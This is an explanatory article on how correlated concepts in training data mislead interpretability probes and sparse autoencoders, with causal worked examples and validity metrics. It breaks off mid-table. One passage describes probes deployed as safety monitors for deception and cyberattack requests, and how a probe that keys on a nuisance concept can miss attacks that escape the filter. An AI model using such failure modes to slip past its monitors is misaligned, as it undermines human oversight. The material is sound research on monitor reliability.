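# Confounded training data in interpretability: how correlated concepts mislead probes and sparse autoencoders

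## Concepts, activations and featurizers

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Much of this work looks for concepts, which are properties of an input that a person could label, such as positive sentiment, past tense or being about science. To find where a language model represents a concept, researchers usually run example texts through it and train a second, much smaller model on the resulting internal numbers. If two concepts mostly appear together in those texts, the smaller model may learn a mixture of the two, or the wrong one, and still do well on every test that uses texts of the same kind.

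Suppose a researcher wants a detector for positive sentiment. She collects sentences, labels each one as positive or not, and trains the detector on what a language model computes for them. Most of her science sentences happen to be positive, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", while her sentences on other subjects are mostly neutral or negative. The detector does well on sentences she held back from training. But it also labels "The expert announces the parameters in recent days" as positive, though that sentence is about science and expresses no feeling. The detector is hypothetical, but Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated the two quoted sentences for an experiment in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that varied how often science and positive sentiment occur together.

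In this example, positive sentiment is the target concept, the one the researcher is looking for. Science is a nuisance concept, a different property that correlates with the target in the data. Such correlations often have an unlabelled common cause, such as the kind of publication the sentences came from.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. An activation has 768 entries in GPT2-small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is easy to handle, and thousands in larger models. To get one vector for a whole sentence, researchers usually average the activations of its tokens or use the last token's activation.

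Single entries of the vector rarely correspond to anything a person would name, but directions more often do. An activation $h$ is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, a direction is another vector $w$ of the same length, and the dot product $w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$ measures how far the point lies along the direction. One point can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, with separate directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak. The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that networks represent concepts in this way.

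Sentiment is one of the better-supported cases. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) generated film reviews from a template, filling in an adjective and a verb that were either both positive (incredible, enjoyed) or both negative (horrible, hated). They then used five methods to extract a sentiment direction from GPT2-small's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every pair of methods, compared with about 0.02 at most for a random direction. On real film reviews, removing the direction from a language model's activations eliminated 76% of its above-chance accuracy at judging sentiment. The template must have helped the methods agree, because its positive and negative sentences differ in almost nothing except the words that carry the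 sentiment, so there was little else to pick up. Natural text is rarely so well controlled. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. It identifies a sentiment direction common to different tones and audiences, then removes it and tests whether what is left has structure that depends on tone and audience.

Not every concept lies along a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the concepts a network uses are linear, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. The weak version is so hard to refute that the survey questions whether it should be called a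 hypothesis. Whether a concept appears linear can also depend on how it is defined. When researchers trained linear classifiers to identify the board state from a network that had learned the game Othello, the classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 99% when trained to distinguish the player's own stones from the opponent's.

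Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when one specifies the network, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset. The dataset matters most for confounded data. Researchers know a concept's true direction, the one along which the network represents it, only in synthetic data, where they set it themselves. Otherwise they estimate it from examples, and any peculiarities of those examples can affect the estimate.

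### Featurizers

A featurizer is a learned map from activations to features, which the researcher hopes will be easier to interpret. A feature is one dimension of the featurizer's output. (Some papers call it a latent, and others, confusingly, use "feature" for the concept itself.)

The simplest featurizer needs only two averages. Take $n_+$ examples that have the concept and $n_-$ that lack it, and subtract one mean activation from the other:

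$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in +} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i \in -} h_i$$

The difference-of-means method sets $w$ to the mean activation of examples with the concept minus the mean activation of examples without it, and scores a new input with activation $h$ as $w \cdot h$. Any average difference between the two groups' activations goes into $w$, whether or not it is related to the concept.

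Positive and negative examples can easily differ in more than the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that detect concepts and steer models, uses 72 positive and 72 negative training examples per concept. When a concept relates to programming, all the positives answer instructions about code, but only about 15% of the negatives do. In addition, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives, while the model under study wrote the negatives. A direction could therefore separate the two groups partly by subject or author. The test set exposes part of this problem because it includes hard negatives, which are texts from GPT-4o-mini that use a related word in another sense.

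A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns from labelled activations of the same sort. It turns the dot product into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance that the input has the concept and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ step by step to lower a penalty, the cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for each example that has the concept and $-\log(1-p)$ for each one that lacks it. A confident mistake therefore costs a great deal. A correct answer that the probe reaches by way of some other concept costs nothing extra.

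Both methods need labels, and both yield one feature for one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains without labels and yields thousands of features at once. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, for example, trained SAEs with anything from 128 to 65,536 features on a single layer of the model Gemma-2-2B. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes the features $f$ from the activation:

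$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. The rebuilt activation $\hat h$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant vector. Training minimises the reconstruction loss,

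$$\|h - \hat h\|^2$$

together with a sparsity term,

$$\lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

which charges for every unit of activity and so pushes most features to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error the SAE will accept in exchange for fewer active features. Top-k SAEs drop the sparsity term and simply keep the $k$ largest features for each input.

The design assumes that any one text involves only a few of the many concepts a network can represent, so in a description with few active features, each feature should correspond to roughly one concept. Training does not guarantee this, since neither term of the loss refers to concepts, and Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with too few features merges correlated concepts. Labels are also needed after training to decide which feature stands for which concept. Mueller and colleagues pick the feature whose values correlate most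 strongly with the concept's labels.

### Scoring and steering

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the detector from the opening example gives 0.9 to a positive sentence about science, 0.6 to a positive sentence from a fantasy story, 0.7 to a neutral sentence about science and 0.2 to a neutral news item. Of the four pairs of a positive and a neutral sentence, it ranks only one wrongly, because the fantasy sentence scores below the neutral science sentence. The AUROC is therefore 3/4, or 0.75.

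Replacing the neutral science sentence with a second neutral news item that scores 0.1 puts all four pairs in the correct order and raises the AUROC to 1, although the detector has not changed. In a collection where most science sentences are positive, few are neutral, so few pairs can reveal the detector's error.

Steering means changing a feature's value inside the network while it runs and observing the effect downstream. A researcher can steer along a single direction $w$ by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. She can also steer with an SAE by setting one feature to a chosen value and passing the decoder's output to the rest of the network.

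Tigges and colleagues used their sentiment direction to steer a model as it continued a glowing film review. As they added larger negative multiples of the direction, the continuations became steadily more negative but stayed largely coherent. Researchers disagree about which featurizer steers best. Wu and colleagues found SAEs weaker than the difference of means at both detection and steering, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues in response that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

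### A frozen network and doubtful data

Confounded training data affects only the featurizer, because the network's parameters are frozen and it always computes the same activation for a given input. When researchers train a featurizer on activations from texts in which a target concept and a nuisance concept correlate, the resulting feature may respond to the target alone, or its value may also change when the nuisance changes and the target does not. Two researchers could use the same network and method and get different features only because they collected different texts.

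Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used two frozen language models to compare probes trained on samples in which target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of cases. At 90%, the probes systematically relied on the nuisance. At 50%, most of this reliance disappeared, but some remained in restaurant reviews, where the target was the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. Klein attributes the remainder to an overlap between the directions for the two opinions in the activations. Balancing the probe's training texts does not remove this overlap because it is a property of the network.

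Probes can also fail because the network changes after they are trained. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports tests of old probes on updated models, across 12 kinds of update. In a targeted set of 216 cases, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired every probe that needed it, without new labels. Realignment would not help a probe that had originally learned the wrong concept, because it would only restore that concept.

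Such errors matter outside research because probes now serve as monitors. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists probes that read out truthfulness, detect deception, flag high-stakes conversations and monitor for misuse in production. They need little extra computation because the network already computes the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) matched the accuracy of a full language model used as a classifier at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When a probe's score for a prompt passes a threshold, the system can intervene instead of simply answering.

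The Gemini probes are meant to detect requests that would help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues point out that these requests closely resemble ordinary defensive security work, so "concerns computer security" is an obvious nuisance concept for "is harmful". A probe that relied on it would flag harmless requests from engineers and could miss an attack that didn't look like security work.

The damage this does depends on what the score triggers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage filter. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity, and a separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. Here a probe that responds to the subject works as intended, and a false alarm only leads to one more check. A miss is worse, because the conversation never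 reaches the second model. In an audit, the harm may be harder to spot. Klein warns that a concept score can encode a person's gender or religion and still pass its accuracy checks.

Changing a model raises a similar problem. Steering with the detector from the opening example would make the model's answers more cheerful but also push them toward science. A researcher who measured only cheerfulness would conclude that she had found the sentiment direction.

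## How a common cause makes two concepts correlate

In the opening example, most of the researcher's science sentences were positive, most likely because of where she got them. University press releases are mostly about science and mostly upbeat, while court reports are usually neither. She may have mixed sentences from both without recording each sentence's source.

The type of source is then a confounder, a common cause of the two concepts. Epidemiologists use the word for a common cause of a treatment and an outcome, which can make a useless treatment appear to work. For featurizers, the problem is that science and cheerfulness predict each other because of the type of source, which the labels leave out, even if neither causes the other.

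*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) describes pictures of people in which foot length and body height correlate because age and sex affect both. A model trained on these pictures may represent both with a single "size" factor. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović et al., 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that learns from 3D-printed objects. Colour has no effect on shape, but the two correlate if the printer can make certain shapes only in some colours.

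### A worked example

Suppose a sentence is equally likely to come from a press release ($C = 1$) or a court report ($C = 0$). Let $T$ be 1 if the sentence is positive (the target) and $N$ be 1 if it is about science (the nuisance). $T = 1$ and $N = 1$ each have probability 0.9 in a press release and 0.1 in a court report. Within one type of source, $T$ and $N$ are independent, so knowing that a press-release sentence is positive doesn't change the probability that it is about science.

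The researcher never sees $C$. To find what she does see, average over the two sources:

$$P(T{=}1, N{=}1) = 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.41$$

$$P(T{=}1, N{=}0) = 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$$

The other two cells follow in the same way.

| | About science ($N=1$) | Not about science ($N=0$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ($T=1$) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
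| Not positive ($T=0$) | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the concepts were independent, every cell would hold 0.25. The correlation coefficient measures how far the table departs from that, on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$\rho = \frac{P(T{=}1,N{=}1) - P(T{=}1)\,P(N{=}1)}{\sqrt{P(T{=}1)\,P(T{=}0)\,P(N{=}1)\,P(N{=}0)}} = \frac{0.41 - 0.25}{0.25} = 0.64$$

When each concept appears in half the examples, as here, the correlation is twice the rate at which the two labels agree, minus one. The labels agree in 82% of sentences, so the correlation is 0.64. By the same rule, Klein's most confounded samples had a correlation of 0.8 if both concepts were balanced.

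Within each source, the correlation is zero because the numerator of the formula is zero. Among press releases, the share of sentences that are both positive and about science is 0.81, which equals 0.9 × 0.9. Among court reports, it is 0.01, or 0.1 × 0.1. The correlation of 0.64 comes entirely from mixing the two sources.

The source correlates with each concept at 0.8, so the concepts correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This product rule always holds when the cause has two values and the effects are independent once its value is known. A hidden source therefore has to correlate with the two concepts more strongly, on average, than they correlate with each other. A single hidden cause can easily explain a moderate correlation, but a near-perfect one requires almost all sentences from each source to have that source's typical tone and topic. To produce a correlation of 0.9 in this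 symmetrical set-up, about 97% of press-release sentences would have to be positive, and about 97% would have to be about science.

### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalized this pattern in *The Direction of Time* (1956). He argued that if two events correlate positively and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once we know whether that cause occurred. In his terms, the cause "screens off" one event from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists four conditions for such a cause, all of which the source type meets. The two events must be independent both when the cause is present and when it is absent, and each must be more likely when it is present.

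Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent, and the correlation is 0.31. When both are ill, the chance that the food was tainted is 88%, so a common cause can explain why two things tend to occur together without being the cause in every case.

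The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates a common cause with cigarette lighters. People who carry a lighter get lung cancer more often, because smoking leads people to carry lighters and also causes lung cancer. If an investigator studies only nonsmokers, carrying a lighter no longer predicts lung cancer. A featurizer researcher could similarly study only sentences from one source, if she knew the source of every sentence.

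In practice she may know it only roughly. If "press release" covers both universities and drug companies, and these differ in tone and subject, some correlation can remain within the category. A second common cause, such as the year of publication, would also leave some correlation. Screening off also doesn't prove that she has found a common cause. If $T$ affected $C$ and $C$ affected $N$, the same independence would appear in the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that some common causes do not screen off their effects, and that some things that screen off two events are not their common cause.

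### Three other origins of the same table

The researcher can get the proportions in the table above (0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41) without any common cause. Suppose science and positive sentiment are independent in a large pool of text, with a quarter of the sentences in each cell. If she keeps 82% of the sentences in which the two labels agree and 18% of those in which they disagree, she is left with half of the pool, divided in those proportions.

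Selection can make two concepts correlate. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins) traces a range of biases in epidemiology to one structure, in which investigators condition on a common effect of two variables or of their causes. Here the common effect is inclusion in the dataset, and the selection need not be deliberate. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will correlate in the collection even if they don't among films overall.

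One concept may also cause the other. Veitch and colleagues suggest that an enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review. If half the reviews are positive, and 82% of the positive reviews and 18% of the others are detailed, the table is the same as before, with detail in place of science.

Finally, the concepts may overlap in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of darts that land at random on a board where region A lies inside region B. Every dart that hits A also hits B, so hitting A correlates with hitting B, but neither causes the other and no earlier event screens them off. "About physics" lies inside "about science" in the same way. No sentence is about physics without being about science, so strict containment leaves one cell of the table empty and gives the table above only if labellers make mistakes. Two concepts that nearly coincide,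 such as "positive sentiment" and "praises something", can fill all four cells. Philosophers usually answer the dartboard case by restricting Reichenbach's principle to distinct events, though they have trouble saying precisely what makes events distinct.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for a correlation this large. *Causal Inference* treats chance correlation separately because it shrinks as the sample grows. With 144 examples, the number that AxBench provides per concept, two independent concepts typically have a correlation of about 0.08, positive or negative.

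### Why the origin matters

A featurizer trains on activations and sometimes labels, neither of which shows why two concepts correlate. But the reason they correlate determines whether a feature that responds to both is wrong, and whether it will keep working.

A correlation that comes from a common cause changes with the mix of sources. In the worked example, it drops from 0.64 to 0.39 if press releases make up 10% of the sentences instead of half. On court reports alone the correlation is zero, and a sentiment detector that had relied on science would get no information about sentiment from it. A correlation that comes from selection lasts only as long as the selection rule. Veitch and colleagues base their theory of new data on this distinction, letting the distribution of the confounder and the rule for inclusion vary while the causal relations stay fixed.

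If enthusiasm makes people write in more detail, the correlation between detail and positive sentiment is more likely to persist than one produced by a common cause. It should appear on other websites and in other years, so a detector that measured detail would still predict sentiment reasonably well there, although it would mistake a detailed complaint for praise.

When one concept contains another, it may be correct for a feature to respond to both. A feature for science, for example, should respond to physics. A feature for physics that responds to all of science is too broad, but this error can't be detected in a collection where physics is the only science. Sparse autoencoders have particular difficulty with such nested concepts.

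Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide which dependences are spurious, since using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable for some purposes. Interpretability researchers have less freedom to decide this. They can use whatever helps if they only want to predict sentiment, but saying that a feature represents sentiment implies a claim about how the feature responds when sentiment changes and the subject does not. Träuble and colleagues similarly say that a good model should be able to represent a person's feet growing while their height stays the same.

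### One experiment, two descriptions

Mueller and colleagues have given two accounts of why science and positive sentiment correlate in their experiment. In the December 2025 version of their paper, a diagram shows an unobserved common cause of both concepts. In the later version, they say that they upsampled sentences in which the two occur together, making such sentences a larger share of the training data, so the correlation comes from selection. They already mention a "subsampled dataset" in the appendix of the December version, so they seem to have corrected the description without changing the procedure.

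For the featurizer, the two descriptions amount to the same thing. The sentences come from a grammar, a set of rules that first fixes a value for each concept and then fills in suitable words at random. Once the concepts have their values, the choice of words does not depend on what brought those values together. Leaving out the grammar's other concepts, the distribution of activations is

$$p(h) = \sum_{t,n} p(h \mid t,n)\; p(t,n)$$

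and the origin of the correlation affects only $p(t,n)$, the four numbers in the table. Suter and colleagues make the same assumption in their formal model, where confounders influence an observation only through the concepts.

A real source affects more of the text than the two correlated concepts. A press release, for example, quotes a professor and names a university, whatever its tone. The activations reflect these features too, so a detector could learn to respond to press-release style, a third concept that nobody labelled. Upsampling sentences from a grammar cannot produce that error. The experiment by Mueller and colleagues is therefore a good test of how a correlation between two concepts affects a featurizer, but it does not test the other effects of a real confounder.

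The difference also affects whether the obvious fix works, which is to give the rarer combinations more weight until all four cells are equal. If selection created the correlation, this fixes the problem. In the worked example, it removes the correlation between science and sentiment, but the source still correlates with sentiment at 0.49, down from 0.8. Almost 99% of the positive science sentences still come from press releases, and almost 99% of the sentences that are neither positive nor about science come from court reports. A detector could still use press-release style as a proxy for sentiment, and the balanced table would not show this.

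Veitch and colleagues prove that the test a detector should pass can depend on whether the correlation comes from confounding or selection. Their theorem concerns detectors whose output would not change if the nuisance changed and everything else stayed fixed. When the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the detector's score should be independent of the nuisance across all the data under confounding, and among examples with the same label under selection, given some further assumptions in the selection case.

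When the concept shapes the text, as in the grammar, only the test within each label applies, whether the data are confounded or selected. In the table, 82% of the science sentences are positive, compared with 18% of the rest, so even a perfect sentiment detector gives science sentences higher scores on average. Requiring independence across all the data would force these averages to match and make the detector less accurate. However, a detector can pass the test within each label and still respond to the nuisance, so passing does not prove that it works.

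### Correlations in the network's own training data

Concepts correlate in the network's own training data as well as in the sentences used to train the featurizer. A network that learned from text in which two concepts usually occur together may link them internally before any researcher trains a probe.

There is good reason to expect this, because simple statistics of a corpus measurably affect a model's activations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that symmetries in how often pairs of words occur together are a primary factor in how language models arrange related concepts, such as the months of the year. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) follows representations from layer to layer in real language models and also finds that they are closely connected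 to co-occurrence.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues deliberately created such a link in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). They further trained the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own grammatical template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording neutral so that only the grammar indicated the domain, or subject area. For example, a sentence about a country said only that the place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" it.

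When they then tested the instruction-tuned models on facts, the models gave the right completion 92–94% of the time with the usual template, but only 40–51% of the time with a template borrowed from another domain. Replacing key words in the usual template with antonyms changed the sentence's meaning, yet the models still gave the original answer 90–93% of the time. Random words with the right parts of speech lowered accuracy to 13–24%, so grammar alone was not enough.

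Template and domain matched perfectly in this training data, a stronger correlation than in natural text. Shaib and colleagues therefore looked for the same weakness in existing models, using templates from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data. On a sentiment task with synonyms substituted into the instructions, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on templates they classed as in-domain and 48% on the others. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 69% and 36%.

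These drops are weaker evidence than they look. Shaib and colleagues did not know which templates the models had seen with which data, so they called a template in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and cross-domain otherwise. A template that fails in its original wording will often fail with synonyms too, for many possible reasons. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2. The fine-tuning experiment avoids these problems because they set the correlation themselves, but they measured the models' answers, not their activations.

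Suppose a researcher trains a probe for geography on one of these fine-tuned models, using every template equally often with every domain. If the network computes similar activations for "about geography" and "has the geography template", the probe may still respond to the template. It would be a poor detector of geography, but it might accurately describe the network, which represents the two similarly. A featurizer that mixes concepts only because of its own training sentences is both a poor detector and an inaccurate description of the network.

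Balancing the featurizer's data does not always show which kind of mixing is present. Klein attributed the mixing that remained in the restaurant reviews to the network, but such mixing can also come from a source that still correlates with the target after balancing. Mueller and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity by changing only the mix of sentences. The ambiguity is harder to avoid with sparse autoencoders trained on web text, because the network learned from similar text, and the same kinds of press release and court report may have shaped both the network and the autoencoder.

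## A proxy that scores as well as the true variable

Researchers usually judge a detector by its AUROC on texts they held back from training. A detector that mixes two concepts can get a perfect result on this test, as Klein shows with a pair of invented scores. With $T$ and $N$ again marking the target and the nuisance as present (1) or absent (0), compare

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

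Under $s_2$, every text with $T=1$ scores at least 1 and every text with $T=0$ scores at most $\alpha < 1$. So $s_2$ ranks all the positive examples above all the negative ones, just as $s_1$ does, and both have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting a text to change $N$ from 0 to 1 while keeping $T$ the same leaves $s_1$ unchanged and raises $s_2$ by $\alpha$.

The second score is a proxy, meaning a feature that predicts the target partly or wholly by responding to a nuisance concept. Much cruder proxies can also score well. Suppose target and nuisance agree in 90% of texts and $\alpha$ is 1.5, so the nuisance has more weight than the target. The score misranks a pair only when the positive example lacks the nuisance (scoring 1) and the negative example has it (scoring 1.5). One in ten positives lacks the nuisance and one in ten negatives has it, so this happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs, and the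 AUROC is still 0.99. Even the nuisance $N$ alone reaches 0.9. If the two concepts were independent in the test texts, these two scores would have AUROCs of only 0.75 and 0.5.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately built proxies using an image-recognition network. For each of 148 concepts, such as horse, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then trained a second probe to detect images without horses that the first probe had mistaken for horses. The second probes were trained without any images of their concept, yet they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

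The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary probes also rely heavily on spurious correlations. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the second probe's examples were selected using the first probe. An image misclassified as a horse may show a cow, in which case the two probes share something like "large four-legged animal", a category that includes horses rather than a concept that merely occurs alongside them.

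### Discriminant validity

Psychologists have long faced the same problem. They cannot look up a person's true intelligence or anxiety, so they have to check each test against other tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that validating a test takes two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that independent ways of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that a test does not agree too closely with tests of other traits.

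Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Its subtests on memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Each also correlated with the matching subtest of a general mental alertness test, at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. The social intelligence subtests therefore correlated no more strongly with one another than with their counterparts in the mental alertness test, and usually less strongly. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait.

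A high AUROC is convergent evidence because it shows that a score agrees with the labels, which are another measure of the same concept. It is not discriminant evidence, which $s_2$ lacks despite its high AUROC.

Discriminant validity is harder to judge when the traits correlate. Many depressed people are also anxious, so even a good depression questionnaire will correlate with anxiety. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a common check of whether the questionnaire predicts outcomes related to depression better than outcomes related to anxiety, but this check has no principled threshold for how much overlap is too much. Klein asks more specifically that the score not depend on the nuisance (anxiety) once the target (depression) is fixed. Among equally depressed patients, the anxious ones should score no higher than the others.

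The same worry applies to embeddings, vectors that summarise whole documents, which social scientists use to measure qualities such as novelty. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, suppose that an embedding consists of a part $c$ for the concept of interest and a part $z$ for everything else. The squared distance between documents $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\|c_i - c_j\|^2 + \|z_i - z_j\|^2$$

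A large distance between two scientific papers could come from a new idea or only from the jargon of a different subfield, and the distance does not show which. Li and colleagues propose having a language model rewrite each text to remove the concept but keep the topic, then subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's. Klein instead uses rewriting to change the nuisance variable and keep the target.

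### Four pairs of concepts

Klein measured how far real detectors behave like $s_2$, using four pairs of target and nuisance.

In the first pair, the target is a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance is their opinion of the food. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 reviews from the website OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed. In one review, "The food was average" became "The food was above average", while the service remained terrible. This produced 15,089 texts, each with labels from five workers. They built the dataset to test methods for explaining a classifier's output. Most of those methods did worse than a simple baseline that looked up a different review with the desired combination of opinions.

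For the second pair, the target is whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance is the person's gender. The texts come from BiasBios, a collection of 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) assembled for *Bias in Bios*. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. A classifier based only on which words appeared in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women were only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised.

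In the last two pairs, the target is negative sentiment in short Amazon product reviews. The nuisance is negation (words such as "not" and "never") in one pair and first person (words such as "I" and "my") in the other. Word lists define both nuisances, so a program can check exactly whether an edit has changed either one.

Klein trained detectors on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models with about 7 and 9 billion parameters, averaging over each text's tokens at seven layers. There were ten standard detectors per layer, or 70 for each model and pair:

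- one difference of means;
- five linear probes, which differ in how strongly training penalises large weights;
- four partial least squares models, which combine 2, 4, 8 or 16 directions that vary together with the label.

Each training sample contained 2,000 texts, and the target and nuisance concepts agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. With balanced concepts, these rates correspond to correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

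Crowdworkers had already written the food edits, and a language model made the edits for the other pairs. In the biographies it swapped only pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In the Amazon reviews it replaced phrases, turning "doesn't work" into "fails" to remove a negation, or "Would recommend" into "I would recommend" to add the first person. Two language models then judged every pair of texts without being told which was the original or what should differ. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the target was unchanged, the text still read well and there was no other major change of meaning. For the Amazon edits, the strength of the opinion also had to stay the same. This left 41% of the food edits, 93% of the gender edits, 58% of the negation edits and 68% of the first-person edits. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much a score moves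 when neither concept changes.

### Leakage, conflict and counterfactual sensitivity

The first of Klein's measures is the usual one, the AUROC for the target on test texts with the same agreement rate as the training texts. Leakage measures how well the score $s$ predicts the nuisance among texts with the same target label:

$$\text{Leak} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \big|\, \text{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T = t) - 0.5 \,\big|$$

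It runs from 0, when the score carries no information about $N$ within either group, to 0.5, when it separates $N$ perfectly in both. It is one way to measure the independence within each label that Veitch and colleagues studied.

The conflict score is the AUROC for the target, computed only on texts where the two labels disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and complain about the food. A detector that follows the nuisance ranks these texts backwards and scores below 0.5.

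Counterfactual sensitivity uses the edits. Let $x_i$ be a text and $x_i'$ its edited version. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the edit moves the nuisance toward the value that usually accompanies the target in training, and −1 if it moves it away. Then

$$\text{CF}_N = \frac{1}{\Delta_T} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \,\big[\, s(x_i') - s(x_i) \,\big]$$

where $\Delta_T$ is the difference between the average scores of texts with and without the target, in a test set where target and nuisance are independent. A value of 0 means no net movement. At 1, changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target normally would.

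The invented scores show how differently these measures behave. At 90% agreement, the values are:

| Score | AUROC | Leakage | Conflict | $\text{CF}_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $T + 0.1N$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| $T + 0.6N$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $T + 1.5N$ | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Leakage jumps to its maximum as soon as the nuisance has any weight, and conflict stays perfect until the nuisance outweighs the target. Only $\text{CF}_N$ gives the weight itself. Real scores are noisy, which makes both changes gradual, so leakage and conflict, which take less effort to measure, are more informative in practice than they look here. Conflict is also perfect for the score $-N$, which doesn't use the target, so Klein treats conflict as a stress test and not as a measure of validity.

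$\text{CF}_N$ averages signed changes, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The study therefore also reports the average absolute change.

### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

After training at 90% agreement, many of the 70 standard detectors had AUROCs statistically equivalent to the best detector's, within 0.01. The table gives the range of $\text{CF}_N$ among these detectors, with Qwen before the slash and Gemma after it.

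| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC | Equivalent detectors | $\text{CF}_N$ of equivalent detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
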